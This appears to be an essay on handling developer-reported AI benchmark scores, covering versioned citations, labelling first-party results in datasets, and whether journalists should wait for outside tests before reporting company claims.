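A citation to a web page that can change should identify the version, as in "OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra: A new generation of intelligence*, 3 September 2026, hallucination rate of 2% in the Internet Archive copy of 21:20 UTC; 4.2% in earlier copies and on 4 September". When a developer offers a fixed document, that is usually the better source. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a publication date, a PDF and a change log, so a researcher can cite the PDF and check the log to see whether a later edition changed the result.

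### When a developer's score may enter a dataset

Excluding first-party scores would leave large gaps in any dataset about frontier models, especially for agent tests and unreleased models, but including them without labels can create false trends. In a dataset with a single column for ARC-AGI-3, the increase from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 99.9% would look like 92 points of progress, when 37 of those points came from changing Astra's harness.

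A dataset can reasonably count a developer's own score as a measurement if the entry identifies the exact model version, benchmark version, harness, effort level, number of attempts and date, and marks the developer as the source. If the developer reports its best result from several runs or settings, the entry should record that too. A score without the harness can go in a separate table of reported claims, where it is still useful for studying what companies announce. ARC Prize makes a similar division between its "Verified" and "Community" leaderboards.

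The scores a developer reports for rival models need more care, because developers often copy them from other sources. The researcher should trace each score to whoever ran the test and record it once, under the tester's name. Otherwise, a leaderboard score copied by three companies will look like three independent measurements.

Labels also let researchers test whether self-reporting affects their conclusions, by running the analysis on all the scores and then on outside scores alone. If a trend disappears in the second run, they should report this, although the smaller sample may be the reason.

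### Should reporters wait for outside tests?

Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who covers AI, argued in Nieman Lab that waiting for outside tests can leave the public uninformed. He compared AGI with climate change, which the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 was human-made, real and imminent. By Hashim's account, newsrooms then spent decades giving false balance to both sides, and the public took the problem less seriously as a result. Other journalists share his concern. Casey Newton has argued that skeptics downplay AI's abilities at their own risk, and Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker has urged people outside the industry to join the discussion, according to a 2025 interview in the Columbia Journalism Review.

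The objection is right that reporters shouldn't stay silent until someone outside the company has tested a claim. An unreleased model may never get an outside test, and if reporters always waited for one, the company would choose when the public hears anything. Reporters who had ignored OpenAI's internal mathematics work in September because nobody could check it would have missed a true story about how fast the field was moving.

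The comparison with Hansen is weaker as an argument for believing companies. Other scientists could examine the temperature records behind his testimony, and their growing agreement was the reason to take it seriously. Outsiders have nothing similar to examine when a developer makes a claim about a private model. Reporters can still follow good climate coverage by explaining how strong the evidence is.

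Reporters can publish a company's claim immediately and update the story when test results come in. On 3 September, a reporter could have written: "OpenAI says its new model, Astra, can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems with little human direction. The company has tightened its safeguards in response." The people who run those systems would have had a warning on the same day as the slogan. The reporter could then have added outside results under the same headline as they arrived, with a note of what had changed.

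In their health study, Sumner and colleagues found no sign that caveats made news coverage less likely. This offers some reassurance to reporters who fear that a qualified story will attract fewer readers, though it concerns coverage rather than readership. Among press releases on correlations, 69% of those with an explicit caveat led to news stories, compared with 51% of those without one. However, few releases had caveats, and press officers may have added them mainly to studies that were going to attract attention anyway.
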